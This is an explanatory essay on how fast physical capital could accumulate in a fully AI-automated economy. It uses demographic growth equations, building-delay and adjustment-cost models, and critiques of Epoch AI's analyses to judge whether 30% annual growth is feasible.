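# How Fast Can Physical Capital Accumulate in an Economy Automated by AI?

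## What is the question, and why does it matter for explosive growth?

Physical capital is the stock of durable produced goods used to make other goods, such as machines, buildings, power plants, vehicles, robots and computers. Artificial intelligence has raised the question of how fast this stock can grow. If AI and robots could do every task needed in production at a competitive cost, which is called full automation, the size of the human workforce would no longer limit output. Some economists and AI researchers think that growth could then become explosive, with world output rising by at least 30% a year. That is about ten times the recent rate. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

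An automated economy would still have to build its factories and power plants. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) raised the possibility that capital can accumulate only so fast, no matter how much is spent.

### Capital, investment and depreciation

The definition of capital is partly a convention. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which keeps the national accounts, counts assets that are used in production for more than a year. The BEA's *Fixed Assets by Type* therefore covers buildings and machines, but also software, songs and the houses people live in. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) puts US fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025. Structures account for $76.7 trillion of this, or four-fifths, and equipment for $11.3 trillion. The rest is intellectual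 property, which is not physical capital. Structures generally take longer to produce than equipment.

Investment is the part of output that goes into new capital. The World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* expresses it as a share of a year's output, counting inventories and purchases of produced assets minus sales. The saving rate, s, is the share of output that people invest rather than consume.

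Part of investment only replaces capital that wears out or goes out of service, a loss called depreciation. US private owners held fixed assets worth $70.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They were losing $4.1 trillion of these assets a year, or about 6%, according to FRED's *Consumption of fixed capital*. Equipment typically depreciates faster (10–20% a year) than structures (2–4%). If Y is yearly output, K the capital stock and δ the depreciation rate, the stock grows each year by sY − δK, which is investment minus depreciation.

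Growth rates are easiest to compare in continuous form, which treats growth as compounding at every instant. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 30% a year becomes ln 1.30, or 0.262 per year. The doubling time is ln 2, or 0.693, divided by the continuous rate.

| Growth over a year | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (world, 2026 forecast) | 0.031 per year | 22.7 years |
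| 10% | 0.095 per year | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 0.262 per year | 2.6 years |
| 65% | 0.5 per year | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 0.693 per year | 1 year |

### Why labour now slows growth

Growth economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because a society can use its output to build more machines. Labour is not accumulable today, but for most of history it was, because more output meant more food, and more food meant more people. Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that this link broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

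With the number of workers fixed, extra machines bring diminishing returns. In Davidson's example, handing out more and more good laptops around the world raises output at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one.

A simple example shows how strongly diminishing returns to capital slow growth. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to K to the power 0.3 times labour to the power 0.7. If capital doubles while labour stays the same, output rises by only 23%, so output per unit of capital falls by 38%. Suppose an economy produces 0.40 units of output a year per unit of capital, invests a quarter of its output and loses 6% of its capital to depreciation each year. Its capital grows at 0.25 × 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.04, or 4% a year. After capital doubles once, output per unit of capital falls to 0.246, investment barely covers depreciation, and capital almost stops growing.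 A higher saving rate only delays this. Real economies keep growing because technology improves and, in some, the number of workers rises. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, puts labour productivity growth in rich countries at about 2% a year.

### What changes if capital can do the work

Suppose now that machines can do everything workers do. Twice as many machines then make twice as much, because the "workers" have doubled too. Output becomes Y = AK, where A is the output-capital ratio, the yearly output from one unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek give A a concrete meaning: the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Investment is sAK and depreciation is δK, so capital grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K leaves the growth rate:

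growth = sA − δ

K has dropped out. The tenth doubling takes no longer than the first, and output grows at the same rate as capital.

This result is weaker than it may look. With an AK technology and the same numbers, the economy of the last example grows at 0.04 per year forever, which is better than stopping but far from explosive. To reach 0.262 per year with 6% depreciation, sA has to be about 0.32. An economy that invests a quarter of its output would need an A of 1.3, one that invests half would need 0.64, and one that invests everything would still need 0.32. Trammell and Korinek themselves note that automation brings rapid growth unless the saving rate is negligible or A is very low, so that capital replicates slowly.

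The argument for explosive growth requires only that capital can easily substitute for labour (an elasticity of substitution above one), not that it can replace workers perfectly. For capital itself to multiply, it is enough for this to hold in the industries that make capital goods. Machines could keep producing more machines even if haircuts still required barbers. But if people still have to do essential tasks, those tasks will continue to limit growth. In a preliminary model by Jones and Tonetti, automation speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by slowly improving labour hold output back so much that by 2060 it is only 19% higher than it would have been without the speed-up.

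### Two forms of the explosive growth thesis

The thesis comes in a weaker and a stronger form, and the two are easy to run together.

In the weaker form of explosive growth, output grows by more than 30% a year. Davidson applies that threshold to gross world product. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. They show that growth can reach 30% with constant technology if society spends part of its investment on AI workers. They estimate that the computing for a human-equivalent AI worker costs roughly $15,000. At that cost, and with negligible depreciation, a saving rate of 20% is just enough for 30% growth.

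That calculation depends on a very high output-capital ratio. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States in 2019, $20 trillion of output from $70 trillion of capital, give a ratio of about 0.29, while their formula for the automated economy implies about 1.5. The ratio rises because each dollar of machines and buildings would have about sixty times as many workers as in 2019 and would yield about eighteen times the output. By comparison, running a machine day and night instead of forty hours a week multiplies its hours by only about four. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the result, and they leave out the cost of robot bodies.

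If the ratio stayed at 0.29, however, even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow at only 23% per year after 6% depreciation, a little short of explosive. That estimate is surely too low for an automated economy, because official counts of capital include houses, which don't produce machines. But growth could be explosive or not depending on where the ratio falls between 0.29 and 1.5.

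In the stronger form of the thesis, growth keeps accelerating, which requires technology to improve as well. Two identical factories with identical staff make twice as much as one, and both can use the same design without using it up. Doubling the factories and staff while also improving the design therefore more than doubles output. If output then goes into more factories, more staff and better designs, each round of growth is faster than the last. In the simplest mathematical version, the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to some power above 1. With a power of 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 20 years, infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years.

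Nobody expects infinite output. Davidson answers the objection by saying that such models hold only within bounds, and that physical limits would end the process long before infinity. The serious claim is that growth would accelerate within those bounds, and it does not need generous assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and calculate that growth accelerates even if doubling every accumulable physical input raises output by only about 60%. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the same kind of runaway growth in a different way. In its model, machines take over more tasks as capital and data accumulate. Either one alone gives only finite growth, but together they feed each other and output becomes unbounded in finite time.

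### The question

All of these models assume that more investment makes the capital stock grow correspondingly faster, with no limit on speed. Erdil and Besiroglu question this assumption in their section on bottlenecks. After discussing land and energy, they add that "just like population, there might be intrinsic timescales" that prevent physical capital from accumulating arbitrarily quickly, and that this, if true, could be a strong objection to explosive growth. The human population cannot double in a year, however rich parents are, and the same may be true of the world's stock of factories.

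The worry that physical capital can't accumulate fast enough differs from the usual worry about resources, which is about how large an economy can become. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold before reaching the planet's limits, but they don't estimate from these limits how quickly that growth could happen. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the review, considers land, energy and the rate of capital accumulation as possible obstacles and finds all three unconvincing, but it gives numbers only for land and energy.

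The review covers capital itself in less depth. Erdil and Besiroglu used a short model of delayed investment to conclude that delays block explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows. They thought this whole family of bottlenecks was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. In their view, the answer depends on how long the fundamental delays are, which they did not measure. Two years earlier, Davidson had included limits on how quickly complex systems can grow in a list of possible bottlenecks, but admitted having spent very little time on the point.

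The size of the limit matters as much as its existence. If capital could grow no faster than 0.5 per year, for example, endless acceleration would be hard to sustain, because output could grow faster than capital only to the extent that each unit of capital became more productive. That ceiling would not rule out growth of 30% a year. A ceiling of 0.1 per year would cast doubt on both endless acceleration and 30% growth.

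### Four ways for capital to grow slowly

"Capital takes time" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

One reason growth could be slow is that capital yields little output relative to its cost, which means a low A in the growth equation. If a factory's machines, buildings and power lines take four years to produce new capital of equal value, growth is slow even if every project finishes overnight.

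A building delay is the time between committing resources to a capital good and getting the first useful output from it. Concrete has to cure, and a half-finished power plant produces nothing. These delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. During a two-year construction project, the rest of the economy grows by 6% if the annual growth rate is 3%, and by 69% if it is 30%.

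Adjustment costs are extra costs of investing that rise with the speed of investment. A firm that wants to build ten plants this year, instead of one a year for ten years, must outbid others for cranes and transformers and will waste more through haste. The firm can build faster by spending more, though each further increase in speed costs more than the last. Spending more does not shorten a pure building delay.

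The last obstacle is the mix of industries in the economy from which growth has to start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong revised in May 2026, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its capital, and notes that the present US economy has too many services and consumer goods and too little mining and heavy manufacturing for this. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition as a self-reproducing robot sector that investors seed with a share of ordinary output. In that model, a larger seed brings the boom forward but leaves the eventual growth rate the same. A bad starting mix therefore delays the boom by years, while the other three obstacles lower the growth rate for as long as they last.

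Law, finance and demand are separate from the four, though on a construction site they can look alike. If a power plant waits four years for a permit and then takes two to build, the building delay is two years, and a legislature could abolish the four-year wait. If lenders refuse to fund the plant, the obstacle is finance. On demand, a reader of the first LessWrong essay asked who, if the economy doubles every month, "is buying a car every other day?" People may prefer to consume more and invest less, which lowers s, or may insist on services from other humans. Erdil and Besiroglu treat regulation and the preference for human-made goods as objections separate from the bottleneck on capital.

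The separation matters because several limits can exist at once while only some of them bind, meaning that relaxing them would raise actual growth. Today's economy is short of workers and slowed by permit queues, so the pace at which it builds factories may be a very poor guide to how fast an automated economy could build them.

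## Is capital like a population with a maximum birth rate?

Erdil and Besiroglu briefly compare capital to a population in their review, and demographers have an equation that makes the comparison precise. A human population has a maximum growth rate, and money does little to raise it. The same equation applies to machines, and it shows why capital also has a maximum growth rate and why that rate is much less fixed.

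### How fast people can multiply

*Modelling the age pattern of fertility* (Ciganda and Todd, 2024) simulates women's reproductive lives month by month. The only inputs are the age at marriage, the monthly chance of conceiving, and the time after each conception when a woman can't conceive again. That time is nine months of pregnancy plus at least six months or so after the birth, with more if she breastfeeds for longer. In populations without birth control, the monthly chance of conceiving peaks at about 15–30%. At 25%, conception takes four months on average, so births come 19 months apart. A woman who marries at 20 then has time for about a dozen children before she is 40, though her chance of conceiving falls as she gets older.

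The Hutterites, religious communities in North America that long rejected birth control, came close to this. The Hutterite wives in Ciganda and Todd's sample, born between 1860 and 1914, married at an average age of 20.6 and had an average of 10.8 children. Garenne, in *Fertility of Ultra-Orthodox Jews in USA*, describes Hutterite marital fertility as the world record. According to Laing's *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (1980), by 1950 Hutterite births exceeded deaths by 41.5 per thousand people a year, a rate at which a population doubles in about 17 years. By 1971 women were marrying three years later, more of them stayed single, and the excess of births over deaths had fallen to about 35.5 per thousand.

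Kenya's national population grew at close to the Hutterite rate. It rose from 5.4 million in 1948 to 21.4 million in 1989, growing 3.3–3.4% a year between censuses, according to the National Research Council's *Population Dynamics of Kenya* (1993). Migration contributed little, but better counting probably explains part of the early recorded growth. In the late 1970s, when women had 7.9 children on average, births exceeded deaths by 38 per thousand people a year.

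Without immigration, human populations therefore seem to have grown by at most about 4% a year. Explosive growth would be more than six times as fast.

Most populations have grown far more slowly than this. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, report growth of 1–3% a year in most of the hunter-gatherer groups that anthropologists and tax collectors have counted. At such rates, 100 people would have become billions in less than 2,000 years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the food supply prevented this, and that spells of rapid growth ended in crashes. The !Kung population of southern Africa barely grew even without a crash. According to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, !Kung births came about four years apart, so a mother had about four children, and only half of these survived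 to have children of their own. World population now grows by 0.8% a year, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, mostly because people have small families.

Biology always set a maximum rate of population growth, but other constraints usually kept growth below it. Capital could also have a maximum growth rate but grow more slowly for other reasons.

### The Euler–Lotka equation

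The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler found a special case of the equation in 1760, and Alfred Lotka, a founder of mathematical demography, generalised it in the early twentieth century. It gives the growth rate of a population from the ages at which women have daughters. (Demographers usually count only women, since they limit the number of births.)

Suppose a population has been growing steadily at a continuous rate g. For every girl born today, only e^(−ga) girls were born a years ago. Let ℓ(a) be the share of girls who survive to age a, and m(a) the number of daughters a woman of that age has per year. Women of age a then account for e^(−ga) ℓ(a) m(a) of today's births, as a fraction of the total. The fractions for all ages have to add up to one:

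Σ e^(−ga) ℓ(a) m(a) = 1

Suppose we discount each daughter that a newborn girl can expect to have at the rate g, over the years between the girl's own birth and her daughter's. The population grows at the rate g that makes the discounted total equal one.

A teaching note from the University of Oslo uses a simpler approximation. If each woman has R daughters who survive to become mothers, and the average age gap between mothers and daughters is T years, the population grows at roughly ln R / T per year. In Kenya in the late 1970s, for example, women had 7.9 children, of whom about 3.9 were girls. If three of these girls survived to become mothers, and the age gap was 29 years, the formula gives ln 3 / 29, or 0.038 per year, which matches the recorded growth of 38 per thousand.

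Timing matters a lot because growth depends on the logarithm of the number of surviving daughters. If Kenyan women had had six surviving daughters instead of three, growth would have risen to 0.062. If they had had the same three daughters at half the age, growth would have doubled to 0.076. Biology severely limits both changes. If every woman had 10.8 children, as the Hutterite wives did, all the children survived, and the average age gap between mother and child was 30 years, the population would still grow by only 5–6% a year.

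### The same equation for machines

In the version for capital, the offspring of a machine are the new capital goods that people pay for with its output.

| In a population | In the capital stock |
|---|---|
| Age at first birth | Building delay |
| Daughters per woman per year | Reinvested output per unit of capital per year, sA |
| Death | Depreciation |
| Average age of mothers at birth | Generation time |

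Start the clock when a firm commits one unit of resources to a new machine. Let y(a) be the output per year that the firm can expect from it a years later. This is zero until the machine is installed and working, and it falls again as machines wear out. If the firm reinvests a share s of the output, the growth rate of capital is the g that solves

Σ e^(−ga) s y(a) = 1

If there is no building delay and capital depreciates at a constant rate δ, then y(a) = A e^(−δa). Adding up over all ages gives sA/(g + δ) = 1, so g = sA − δ, the same formula as before. A building delay makes all of a machine's offspring arrive later, which lowers g even if the machine produces just as much over its life.

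If an economy reinvests everything (s = 1), its growth rate g equals the internal rate of return on the machine, which is the interest rate at which its future output is worth exactly what the machine cost.

The equation also implies that g has a maximum. A higher g shrinks every term on the left, so only one value of g makes the sum equal to one. Saving more raises that value, but nobody can reinvest more than the whole output. So g reaches its maximum when s is 1 and producers use the best available methods.

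An automated economy with a modest sA of 0.10 and depreciation of 6% grows at 4% a year, slightly faster than Kenya's population did when its growth peaked. A unit of capital leaves only 0.10/0.06, or 1.67, successors over its life, compared with a Kenyan mother's three surviving daughters. Capital still grows as fast because its successors arrive sooner. The average age of the "parent" is 1/sA, or 10 years, instead of 29. For capital to grow 30% a year with the same depreciation, that average age would have to be about three years.

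### How slow population growth limits the whole economy

A limit on one input matters most if it holds back everything else. In Appendix C of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu set out economists' standard explanation of how a limit on population growth does this. In their model, output depends on technology, capital and labour. Some workers do research, which improves technology, and the number of workers grows at a rate n that biology limits.

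The growth of technology depends on γ, which measures how much extra researchers add to the flow of new ideas, and φ, which measures how much existing technology helps in finding the next improvement. In the long run, technology grows at γn/(1 − φ). Erdil and Besiroglu take γ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8 from surveys of the literature, which makes this rate equal to n. They set α, the weight of capital in production, at 0.3 and conclude that output grows at about 1.5n.

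That figure is too low for their own model. On a steady path output has to grow as fast as capital. If capital grew faster, investment, which is a fixed share of output, would shrink relative to the capital stock until it could no longer sustain that growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for capital gives 2.43n, while their formula for output gives 1.43n. The mistake is in the output formula, which multiplies the growth rate of technology by 1 − α when it should add the two terms. The growth of output, g, is the growth of technology plus 0.3 times the growth of capital plus 0.7 times the growth of labour:

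g = n + 0.3g + 0.7n, so g = n + n/0.7 = 2.43n

If the number of workers grew by 3% a year, output could therefore grow by about 7.3% a year, and not 4.5%.

The multiple depends heavily on how hard new ideas are to find. The estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that technology grows only about 0.32 times as fast as research effort, so the corrected formula gives (1 + 0.32/0.7)n, or about 1.46n. The original "about 1.5n" may therefore be close to the truth, though not for the reason the appendix gives.

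Either way, growth is proportional to n, so a cap on population growth also caps the growth of output. The saving rate doesn't appear in the formula, so saving more can't permanently raise growth. The cap applies only to long-run growth, since a poor country can grow faster for decades by adopting existing technology, as China did at around 10% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use population as a precedent. They say economic growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or thirtyfold, since the agricultural era, and that one bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. A rule of thumb for predicting from so few cases gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up a further tenfold. Their own estimate is substantially lower, which seems reasonable because a single case is very weak evidence of how often bottlenecks appear and no evidence that capital will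 be the next one.

### Where machines differ from organisms

Technology has raised human population growth mainly by keeping people alive. In Kenya the death rate fell from about 25 per thousand around 1940 to 14 in the late 1970s, and the National Research Council attributes the country's rapid growth to this decline. The recorded birth rate rose too, but perhaps only because the data improved. There is a limit to how much falling mortality can raise growth. Among the Hutterites of 1950, Laing's figures imply only 4.4 deaths per thousand people, so eliminating all deaths would have added less than half a percentage point to their annual growth. Any further increase would have required earlier or more frequent births, and the nine months of pregnancy limit how often women can give birth.

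Engineers can change every term in the equation for machines. They can design a machine that needs less material, produces more per hour or takes less time to build. Builders can also save time by having one crew assemble equipment in a workshop while another pours the foundations, although some steps must wait for others. Owners can get more output from most machines by running them through the night, but pregnancy already continues day and night, so it can't be sped up this way.

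Society can also choose which capital to build, whereas a population can't choose to consist mostly of women of childbearing age. To grow faster, an economy can build machine tools and power plants first and houses later. It can also give up durability for speed. At growth of 3.1% a year, output twenty years from now has a weight of 54% in the equation, but at 30% a year its weight is only 0.5%. A fast-growing economy would therefore gain almost nothing from making factory buildings last fifty years, and would do better with cheap sheds that are ready in months.

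The contrast is greatest for workers. A human worker needs about twenty years of care and education, and parents and teachers have to start again with every child. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a company can train an AI system once and then run it on as many computers as it has. It can also test several systems and copy only the best. A new AI worker therefore needs no training of its own, but it does need a chip, electricity and, for manual work, a robot body. How fast the workforce can grow then depends on how fast those things can be produced.

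Machines can't reproduce as easily as animals. A rabbit needs only food and a mate, but a lathe can cut only some of the parts for another lathe. Other industries have to smelt the steel, generate the electricity and make the control chips, and those industries need machines of their own. A birth rate therefore applies only to the whole network of industries, so the "one unit of capital" in the equation has to be a bundle that contains some of everything the network needs. Demographers face a similar problem when they follow many age groups at once, and they use a table of how much each group contributes to the others. The same method works for an economy, with industries in place of age groups.

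If one essential industry is slow to expand, it can hold back all the others. This is probably the best reason to take the analogy seriously, because making robots quickly is of little use if the power plants take years to build. But an economy can work around slow-to-produce inputs in ways an embryo can't. Firms can order them years ahead, use less of them or find substitutes. A single country can also import them, though the world as a whole cannot.

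Erdil and Besiroglu were therefore right to suspect that capital has a timescale of its own. With any given set of methods, machines take time to build and produce only so much, so no amount of saving can push growth above a certain rate. That limit rises whenever people or AI systems find a faster way to build something. The maximum growth rate of a human population, about 4% a year, doesn't indicate where the limit for capital lies, because it depends on how long pregnancy and childhood take.

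## How much do building delays and adjustment costs slow growth?

In the Euler–Lotka equation, how much a building delay lowers growth depends on its length and on sA, the output reinvested each year per unit of capital. In the simplest case, capital never wears out, and growth without a delay equals sA.

### A fixed delay

Suppose that every capital good takes exactly T years to build, and that firms commit all the resources at the start. The capital that comes into use today then results from investment T years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a continuous rate g, output T years ago was e^(−gT) times today's output. New capital therefore arrives at a rate of sA·e^(−gT) per unit of existing capital, and this rate has to equal g:

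g = sA·e^(−gT), or g·e^(gT) = sA

Building delays slow growth more when they are longer and when the economy would otherwise grow faster. If sA is 0.3, a three-month delay lowers growth from 0.30 to 0.28 per year. If sA is 0.8, a five-year delay lowers it from 0.80 to 0.24.

Most of the capital in that second economy is unfinished. For every dollar of capital in use, the economy has $2.30 in projects that don't yet produce anything. At growth of 3.1% a year, the same five-year delay would leave only 16 cents in unfinished projects per dollar of capital in use.

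Multiplying the equation by T and taking logarithms gives gT + ln(gT) = ln(sAT). When the delay is long, the ln(gT) term is fairly small, and growth is roughly ln(sAT)/T. This approximation is crude, giving 0.28 for the last example when the exact answer is 0.24. It shows that growth rises only with the logarithm of A when delays are long. Doubling A, so that each machine produces twice as much, raises growth from 0.24 to 0.32, whereas without the delay growth would have doubled. Halving the delay to two and a half years raises growth slightly more, to 0.34. A given percentage cut in building time raises growth more than the same percentage rise in A once gT exceeds 1, meaning that the economy grows by a factor of more than 2.7 during a single project.

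*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) draws a similar distinction between individual technologies. Firms can produce electronics quickly, so the rate of reinvestment limits how fast they can expand production. For power plants and infrastructure, the limit may be how fast builders can finish them.

Economists have also built the fixed delay into full growth models, in which people choose how much to save. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, describes a 2008 model by Bambi in which output is proportional to the capital stock d years earlier. The timing of past investment therefore matters as well as its total. If firms stop investing for a year, a gap in new capital appears d years later.

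### A gradual delay

In Appendix E of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu make a different assumption, namely that capital arrives gradually. Let I be the rate at which new capital comes into use. It moves towards the amount that people save, sY, at a speed η (the Greek letter eta):

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

In steady growth, capital grows at the rate g, so I = gK. Investment grows at the same rate, so dI/dt = g²K. Putting these into the second equation, with Y = AK, gives

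g² + ηg = sAη

The assumption implies that each dollar of savings becomes productive capital at a random time, at a rate of η per year that doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. The average wait is 1/η years. If the average wait is two years, 39% of the capital arrives within the first year, and 8% has not arrived after five.

Erdil and Besiroglu highlight the case in which η equals sA. Growth is then (√5 − 1)/2 times sA, or 62% of what it would be without the delay.

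The table compares the two kinds of delay at sA values of 0.3 and 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.3 as their threshold case for explosive growth. An economy with an output-capital ratio of 1.5 would have to reinvest a little over half its output to reach 0.8.

| Average delay | sA = 0.3, fixed | sA = 0.3, gradual | sA = 0.8, fixed | sA = 0.8, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
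| 6 months | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 2 years | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 5 years | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

When sA is 0.8 and the average delay is five years, growth is 27% a year with a fixed delay, just short of explosive, and 37% with a gradual one. At the same sA, depreciation of 6% a year would lower growth by a further 0.03 to 0.04, whether the average delay is two years or five.

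Growth is faster with a gradual delay because some capital arrives early and starts producing more capital. In the five-year case, only a third of the capital arrives within two years, but it accounts for 64% of the total weight in the Euler–Lotka equation. The 37% that takes more than five years accounts for only 8%. Growth in a fast-growing economy therefore depends mostly on the quickest projects, and the average building time can be a misleading guide to it.

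Real delays probably fall between the two extremes, since few projects finish immediately and few take exactly the planned time. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) describes a standard way to model such delays, the linear chain trick, which breaks a delay into a chain of stages that each end at a random moment. The more stages, the less the total time varies. If sA is 0.8 and the average delay is five years, growth is 0.31 with a single stage, 0.28 with two equal stages, 0.26 with four, and 0.24 with a completely fixed delay.

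### Projects that need all their parts

In the gradual model, equipment that arrives early is useful by itself. This is true of a truck, but not of a turbine whose power plant is unfinished. If the turbine takes six months to make and the building takes three years, a turbine ordered at the start would sit in storage, so a sensible firm would order it later and have both ready together. How much the delay slows growth then depends on how long each dollar is tied up before the plant opens.

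Economists call this kind of delay "time to build." *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Prescott and Kydland, 1982) made it a central feature of a model of the US economy fitted to quarterly post-war data. Prescott and Kydland built the model to explain booms and recessions, not to find how fast an economy could grow. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Christiano and Todd, 1996) describes a project in that model as taking four periods and using the same amount of resources in each.

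It is easy to work out what evenly spread spending does to steady growth. A dollar that a firm spends u years before the opening could have grown to e^(gu) dollars by the opening if the firm had put it into something that worked at once. Averaged over a project of T years, this raises the effective cost of capital by a factor of (e^(gT) − 1)/(gT). Growth multiplied by this factor has to equal sA, which gives

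g = ln(1 + sAT)/T

If a firm spreads its spending evenly over a one-year project and sA is 0.3, the continuous growth rate is 0.262, which compounds to exactly 30% a year. With a five-year project and an sA of 0.8, the continuous rate is 0.32, compared with 0.24 if the firm has to pay for everything at the start.

In the five-year project, the average dollar is tied up for two and a half years before it becomes productive. If the delay were exactly that long for every dollar, growth would be 0.34. If the delay varied randomly, as in the gradual model, and each piece of capital were useful on arrival, growth would be 0.40. Variation in timing therefore raises growth when each piece of capital can be used independently, but lowers it when pieces can't be used until others arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu's model is somewhat optimistic on this point, particularly for factories and power plants, which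 need nearly all their parts before they can produce anything.

Christiano and Todd add a planning phase in which firms use few resources, and find that this makes the model match the timing of US business cycles better. Such a phase barely slows steady growth, because firms that expect growth can start planning earlier. If planning ties up no resources, its length has no effect on the growth rate. Planning does delay investment when a boom comes as a surprise, because firms have no plans ready.

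### Can the delays be ignored?

Erdil and Besiroglu think the typical investment delay is probably a few years, but conclude that its effect on growth "can be safely ignored", perhaps with slightly more conservative values for the model's other parameters. Part of their argument rests on what looks like a mistake.

Appendix E compares η with the output-capital ratio A, which it takes to be 2/3 per year, and attributes this figure to the calculation in Appendix D. But the formula in Appendix D is

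growth = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

where c is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. At their $15,000, growth is about 1.5 times s, so A is 1.5 per year. Since 2/3 is 1 divided by 1.5, they probably turned the number upside down.

The slip makes delays look less important than they are. Erdil and Besiroglu say that a delay has little effect unless η is far below 4sA. They leave out the 4 and the s because they say A dominates the order of magnitude, and conclude that the average delay would have to be much longer than 18 months to matter much. With an A of 1.5, the same reasoning lowers that threshold to 8 months, and delays of a few years are several times longer than that.

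In their threshold case, with a saving rate of 20% and an sA of 0.3, a gradual delay averaging two years cuts growth to 0.21, or 23% a year. Getting back to 30% a year would require an sA of 0.40, which the economy could reach by saving 27% of output or if the cost of an AI worker fell to about $10,000. With a gradual delay averaging five years, growth of 30% a year would require saving 40% of output, and with a fixed delay of five years, 65%. With a fixed delay of ten years, that growth rate would be impossible at this A, even if people saved everything.

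Delays of a year or two do not refute the explosive growth thesis, and Erdil and Besiroglu are right that A and s are more uncertain. Raising A from 0.29 to 1.5, the range in their figures, changes growth far more than a two-year delay does. But a delay can determine whether growth is explosive in marginal cases, and it reduces growth by a larger proportion the faster the economy would otherwise grow. If an economy with an A of 1.5 reinvested everything, a two-year delay would cut its growth from 1.5 per year to 0.65 if the delay is gradual and 0.52 if it is fixed. That would still be explosive, but less than half as fast as without the delay.

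### Paying more to build faster

The simplest assumption about adjustment costs is that they rise with the square of investment. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, makes this assumption for all capital other than computing hardware. To add an amount i to a capital stock K in a year, society has to spend

i + a·i²/(2K)

Here a is roughly the number of years society would need to double its capital without serious extra costs. The default is one year, and users can vary it between six months and two years.

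If nothing wears out, i equals gK in steady growth, and total spending equals sAK. Dividing by K gives

g + a·g²/2 = sA

Dividing Erdil and Besiroglu's equation by η gives g + g²/η = sA, which has the same form. An adjustment cost with an a of one year therefore slows steady growth exactly as much as a gradual delay averaging six months. GATE's default reduces growth from 0.30 to 0.26, or from 0.80 to 0.61. An a of two years, the top of the range, has the same effect as an average delay of one year.

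The equivalence holds only for steady growth. GATE has no building delay, so enough spending can produce new capital immediately. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a sudden rise in saving, however large, takes time to produce any new capital.

GATE treats computing hardware as much harder to expand, with an exponent of 4 instead of 2 in its cost formula and a timescale of two years. If society replaces the 30% of its hardware that fails each year and also expands the stock by 30% a year, the formula implies that a unit of hardware costs 4.3 times as much as it would without adjustment costs. If the stock expands by only 3% a year, the multiple is 2.5. Epoch AI based the timescale on how long chip plants take to build, but chose the exponent based on its judgement that chip supply chains are unusually hard to expand. It lists these adjustment costs among the model's very uncertain inputs.

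GATE's documentation also overstates the cost in the milder, quadratic version. In its example, a society spends an amount equal to its whole stock of hardware in one year, with a timescale of one year. The documentation puts adjustment costs at about 70% of the spending, but the formula gives 27%, so about 73% of the spending turns into hardware.

### What investment data show

Mainstream economics uses adjustment costs to explain why firms don't immediately acquire all the capital they want. With quadratic costs, the last unit of capital a firm adds costs 1 + ag times the normal price. The firm keeps investing until this cost equals the value of a unit of capital already in place. James Tobin proposed in 1969 that investment depends on the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its capital, which economists call Tobin's q. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and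 the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) cites a 1982 paper by Hayashi for the link between adjustment costs and q. If adjustment costs rise more and more steeply with investment, capital accumulates gradually, and the standard theory of investment is equivalent to Tobin's.

With GATE's default, growth of 30% a year implies a q of 1.26. Investors would pay 26% more for a working factory than it normally costs to build one, because building another immediately would cost that much.

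The theory fits data on individual firms poorly. It implies that q alone should be enough to predict a firm's investment, but Eberly, Rebelo and Vincent note that the firm's cash flow and past investment also help predict it in virtually every data set economists have tried.

Firms invest in bursts. In *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006) estimated several kinds of adjustment cost using data on about 7,000 large US manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1988. Plants invested almost nothing in about 8% of years and added more than a fifth to their capital in nearly 20% of years. These bursts accounted for about half of all investment. Smoothly rising costs can't explain this pattern, because they encourage firms to spread investment out. A fixed cost of investing, such as shutting down a production line to rearrange it, encourages firms to wait and then invest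 a lot at once. Cooper and Haltiwanger found that a mixture of smooth and fixed costs fits the data best.

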